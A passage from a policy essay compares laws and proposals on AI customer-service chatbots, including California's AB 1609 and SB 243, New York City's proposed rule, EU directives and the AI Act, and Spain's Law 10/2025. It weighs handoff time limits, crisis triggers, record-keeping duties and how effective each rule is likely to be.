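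Business groups objected to almost every part of the March version. A coalition of trade associations argued in the California Chamber of Commerce's *AB 1609 (Zbur) Customer Service Chatbots* (2026) that it would force companies to open phone lines they had never offered, staff them with hundreds or thousands of people, and rush those staff through delicate cases. The letter's best example is a caller who claims to be the executor of a dead customer's estate and wants to move a pension. Staff have to verify the death and the caller's identity and legal authority, often while the caller is grieving, and a mistake could give the money to a thief.

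The legislature conceded most of these points.

| | March 2026 version | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Time to reach a person | 5 minutes | 15 minutes, or an appointment within one business day |
| Limit on a single hold | 5 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Limit on all holds together | 10 minutes | 1 hour |
| Strength of the duty | Fixed limits | Good-faith effort |
| Hours | 8 am to 6 pm | The company's regular business hours |
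| New phone line | Required for some companies | Not required |
| Process for complaints about not reaching a person | Required | Not required |
| Maximum penalty | $10,000, only for a pattern or practice of violations | $5,000, then $10,000, with no need to show a pattern |

The penalty is the only row where the final law is partly stricter, because a single violation is now enough to trigger it. The April version also had an exception for cases where time pressure might increase fraud or financial harm. The exception addressed the executor example, but almost any company could have used it by claiming that hurrying its staff increased the risk of mistakes. The final law drops the exception and relies on good faith.

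InternetWorks, an association of online companies, still opposed the bill in June. It argued that the bill required phone support, covered free services, and would discourage companies from offering AI because a chatbot used by even a few customers could trigger the duties. By then these objections no longer applied. The bill did not require new phone lines, it covered large businesses whether or not they had a chatbot, and it excluded services with a free option. That exclusion is unclear, since a company with a free tier might argue that it has no duties to its paying customers either.

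In August the Business Software Alliance's *AB 1609 (Zbur) Customer service chatbots* (2026) raised a narrower complaint, arguing that the law's exemption for business customers should depend on whom the person is acting for. The law exempts only channels that a company keeps solely for business customers, so it still applies when a business customer uses a shared support page. The objection is reasonable, but it concerns companies' costs more than harm to consumers, and the legislature did not adopt the change.

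The argument that time limits make staff hurry deserves more weight. AB 1609 does not limit how long a conversation can last, but a manager with a growing queue may press staff to finish their current conversations quickly. Hathaway and colleagues' experiments suggest that even a small penalty can change workers' behaviour more than a company intended. A bank could reduce this risk by having enough staff to meet the limits and not setting individual time targets for the team that talks to vulnerable customers.

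A shorter limit would probably cost less than the Chamber feared, not counting new phone lines. A bank with 30 escalations an hour would need seven staff to answer 95% of customers within 15 minutes and eight to do so within five, according to the queueing formula used earlier. The Chamber gave no total cost in its letter to compare with these estimates.

The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, pointed out in *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) that the bill did not require companies to record how long customers waited, so the attorney general would have to prove violations from complaints alone. The final law still does not require these records, and it no longer requires the complaints process either. Prosecutors may therefore have less evidence than under the version the foundation criticised.

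The foundation proposed judging companies by whether customers get their problems resolved, whoever resolves them. This is attractive because a customer can reach a person in two minutes and still not recover a wrongly charged fee. The FCA's Consumer Duty already takes this approach by requiring UK financial firms to monitor their customers' outcomes. But companies can manipulate resolution figures more easily than recorded waiting times, and they commonly count people who gave up as successes. A better law would probably set a time limit and also require companies to record what happened to the customer's money or request.

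Vendors are already preparing for the change. According to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026), Salesforce, Zendesk and Genesys are building handoffs into their AI products, and Zendesk no longer charges for conversations that a human finishes. This makes handoffs cheaper for Zendesk's clients, but it also means that Zendesk, like Intercom, earns more when its assistant finishes the conversation without a human.

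### New York City's proposal

New York City has proposed a rule that would apply earlier in a conversation. Sundaram (2026), in *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*, reports that companies would have to disclose that they use automated customer service and let customers talk to a person. The systems would also have to help customers in a "reasonable and timely manner", without repeatedly giving them irrelevant or incorrect information.

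That last requirement is the most relevant to Ruth, because her assistant gave her a false answer about refunds. AB 1609 doesn't address whether a chatbot's answers are true. The city's rule could make the bank responsible for the false answer, even if Ruth never doubted it or asked for someone else.

Gold (2026) adds in *Mamdani takes on AI chatbot 'doom loops' in New York* that businesses would have to connect customers with a person quickly if a chatbot could not fulfil their request. Because this duty would apply whenever the chatbot failed, it would help customers who keep trying without knowing what to type. But a company still has to recognise the failure, and Ruth's assistant detected none. If the bank decided for itself when its chatbot had failed, its least accurate assistants might appear to need the fewest handoffs.

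The proposal would also require records that AB 1609 does not. According to *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped*, a post on the commentator's blog Chatbots Behaving Badly, businesses would have to count the interactions they resolved without a transfer and those involving customers who had used the system in the previous 72 hours. Their logs would distinguish customers who reached a person from those who only joined a queue. A business that offered no route to human help would be presumed to be acting deceptively and unconscionably unless it rebutted that presumption.

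Reporting both counts would make it harder to present every avoided transfer as a success. If 80% of interactions ended without a transfer but 30% involved customers who had used the system in the past three days, the city would have reason to ask why those customers had come back. But neither count would include Ruth as a failure unless she came back. According to the blog, the logs also would not show whether the person who took over had corrected the charge.

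Samuel Levine, New York City's consumer protection commissioner, told reporters that companies had used technology to ignore complaints and obstruct refunds. The city cited research by Columbia Law School and the advocacy group Protect Borrowers, according to the group's own *NYC Proposes Rule Banning AI Chatbot Abuses* (2026). The city can already act against some chatbots without the proposed rule. It has sued the car-shopping site CarGurus, which it accuses of using a misleading chatbot, according to Newsroom America's *NYC's "Click-to-Cancel" Rule Takes Effect as DCWP Unveils Complaint Portal* (2026).

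Ashurst Perkins Coie's *New York City proposes rules for automated customer service* explains that, under the proposal, failing to disclose the automation clearly at the start would count as a deceptive trade practice. The city would then not have to argue in each case that hiding the automation was deceptive. The public can comment until December 2026, and the city may still change the text.

### Duties that start from danger

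California also has a law, SB 243, that imposes a duty when a user expresses suicidal thoughts. It covers companion chatbots, which the Senate Judiciary Committee describes as AI systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. The bill became law on 13 October 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB243* (2025), and took effect at the start of 2026. New York State has had a similar law since November 2025.

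Under SB 243, a company may not let its companion chatbot talk to users unless the company has a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include showing users who express suicidal thoughts or an intention to self-harm a notice that refers them to a crisis service, such as a hotline. The law does not require the company to pass the conversation to its staff. The company must publish details of the protocol on its website.

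SB 243 excludes chatbots that a company uses only for customer service. The exclusion probably seemed natural, since few people turn to a bank's chatbot for companionship, but it leaves out bank customers in crisis. If Ruth had told her bank's assistant plainly that she wanted to die, neither Californian law would have required the bank to respond, because SB 243 would not have covered the assistant and AB 1609 would have required action only if she asked for a person.

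From July 2027, companion chatbot companies must also report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention. Each report must include how many crisis referrals the company issued in the previous year and what protocols it uses to detect and respond to suicidal thoughts. The public will then have figures that few companies now publish, but a count of referrals is hard to interpret by itself.

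The trigger in the first example flagged 112 of 10,000 conversations, of which 12 involved a customer at risk. If its specificity fell from 99% to 98%, it would flag about 212 conversations but still catch only those 12. The company's annual report would show almost twice as many referrals, which a reader could mistake for better protection or a rise in distress. The state would learn more if companies also reported the number of conversations, the share of flags that trained reviewers confirmed, and an estimate of missed cases from a random sample.

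Unlike AB 1609, SB 243 lets people sue. Someone injured by a violation can seek a court order and the larger of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, plus legal fees. The threat of lawsuits gives companies a reason to comply even if the state has no staff to enforce the law. It may also encourage them to show a hotline number at the slightest hint of danger, because an unnecessary referral is unlikely to lead to a lawsuit. People who see the same notice whenever they mention feeling sad may stop reading it.

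Extending a duty of this kind to banks would require care. A customer's request is easy to recognise and leaves the decision with them, but detecting danger means analysing private messages and misjudging many of them. Varadarajan and colleagues also found that people with more severe problems wanted crisis escalation less. A law could therefore require a bank to offer a trained person when its system detects possible danger, but let the customer decline the transfer.

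The wording of such a law would affect how hard companies looked for customers at risk. If the duty began only when a bank detected such a customer, a bank with no detection system would have no duty, and installing a good system would create legal risk. SB 243 partly avoids this problem by requiring a protocol before the chatbot can operate. For banks, lawmakers could set a minimum detection standard and require regular checks of unflagged conversations, though the small number of real cases would make the standard hard to test.

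### European rules

The EU's Consumer Rights Directive, which is older than its AI rules, requires businesses that sell online or by phone to tell customers, before a purchase, how to contact them quickly and communicate efficiently. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice interpreted this duty in a German consumer federation's case against Amazon. The federation argued that Amazon did not make its phone number clear enough and that its callback service and online chat were no substitute.

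The court ruled that the directive did not require a business to set up a phone line in every case. Other means, such as a callback or a chat, could be enough if they allowed direct and efficient communication. The EU was already revising the directive, and since May 2022 businesses have had to provide a phone number and an email address. The ruling still matters because, under it, efficiency depends on whether communication works, not only on which channel a company uses. The court did not decide whether an AI assistant alone could ever be efficient enough.

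Since 19 June 2026, a newer directive has given customers buying financial services at a distance an explicit right to request and obtain human intervention if the company uses online tools such as chatbots. The right applies before they sign a contract and, in "justified cases", afterwards. The directive sets no time limit in minutes, and national laws determine the penalties.

If Ruth lived in the EU, she would have a clear right to ask about fees while opening her account. Because her dispute arose later, she would have to show that her case was justified. Three fees in a month and a false answer seem good grounds. But this right, too, depends on the customer making a request, and a customer who believes the false answer will not know she has grounds to make one.

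Spain's customer-service law, Law 10/2025, sets more precise rules for large companies and suppliers of basic services such as energy, water and telecommunications, which have until late December 2026 to adapt. They may not rely on automated answers alone, and customers can ask for a person. Companies must answer 95% of phone requests for a person within three minutes on average, measure the quality of their service and have it audited.

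A percentage target partly addresses the Reason Foundation's objection to rigid limits, because it leaves room for a sudden rise in calls. But a company can meet the target while the remaining 5% of callers wait much longer. If those callers have the most complicated problems, the average won't show it. Auditors should therefore look at the longest waits and what those callers wanted.

The EU's AI Act has the strictest duties to monitor a system after release, but they apply only to high-risk systems, and most customer-service assistants are not classed as high-risk. The provider of a high-risk system must collect and analyse data about its performance throughout the system's life and report serious incidents to the authorities, usually within 15 days. A company that uses the system must also monitor it and keep its logs for at least six months.

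The EU had planned to apply the high-risk rules from August 2026. In 2026 it agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Fines for breaking these rules can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. An assistant that decided whether Ruth could have a loan would probably be high-risk, while one that gave her wrong information about a fee would not.

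The Act also treats triggers differently depending on the type of data they analyse. Its list of high-risk uses includes systems that infer emotions from biometric data, such as a person's voice. A bank's software that detected distress in callers' voices could therefore fall under the monitoring duties, while software that detected it from the same words in a chat would not. The distinction makes sense as a protection against intrusive technology, but it does not reflect the harm a customer might suffer if the software missed their distress.

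One of the Act's duties does apply to ordinary assistants. Since 2 August 2026, providers have had to design them so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is already obvious. Knowing this might make Ruth more likely to check what the assistant told her about refunds, but it would not bring a human into the chat.

### Whether these laws reduce harm

No published evaluation appears to have measured whether any of these laws reduced harm to consumers. It is too early to evaluate most of them, since AB 1609 has not taken effect, New York City's rule is still a proposal, and the first reports under SB 243 are due in 2027. The EU's rules on contact are older, but a study would have to separate their effect from many other changes in how people shop.

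AB 1609 is unusually well suited to research because it protects customers according to where they live. If a national bank runs the same assistant in California and Nevada but gives the new rights only to Californians, researchers could compare how often customers in each state recovered a wrongly charged fee before and after January 2027. If the bank gives the rights to everyone, researchers could instead compare businesses just above and just below the $500 million threshold, although they may differ in other ways.

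The main obstacle would be a lack of data, since the law does not require companies to record waiting times or outcomes. Researchers would need companies to share their records or a prosecutor to obtain them. The number of complaints would be a poor substitute, because publicity about a new right could make people complain more even as service improved.

The laws and proposals differ most in what starts the duty and in what companies have to record.

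| Rule | Who must comply | What starts the duty | Time limit | Monitoring or reporting | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB 1609, California | Businesses with over $500 million in revenue | A request for a person | 15 minutes, or an appointment within one business day | None | Up to $5,000, then up to $10,000 per violation |
| SB 243, California | Companion chatbot companies | A user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to self-harm | None stated | Annual report with the number of crisis referrals | Actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is larger |
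| New York City's proposal | Businesses that use automated customer service | The start of the contact, a request, or the chatbot's failure | "Reasonable and timely" | Logs, and counts of untransferred and repeat interactions | City penalties for deceptive practices |
| Consumer Rights Directive, EU | Businesses that sell at a distance | An approaching purchase | Contact must be quick | None | Set by national law |
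| Financial contracts, EU | Companies that sell financial services at a distance with online tools | A request for a person | None stated | None | Set by national law |
| AI Act, high-risk rules, EU | Providers and users of high-risk AI | Release or use of the system | Usually 15 days to report a serious incident | Monitoring throughout the system's life | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| Law 10/2025, Spain | Large companies and suppliers of basic services | A request for a person | Three minutes on average for 95% of phone requests | Quality measurement and audits | Fines under consumer law |
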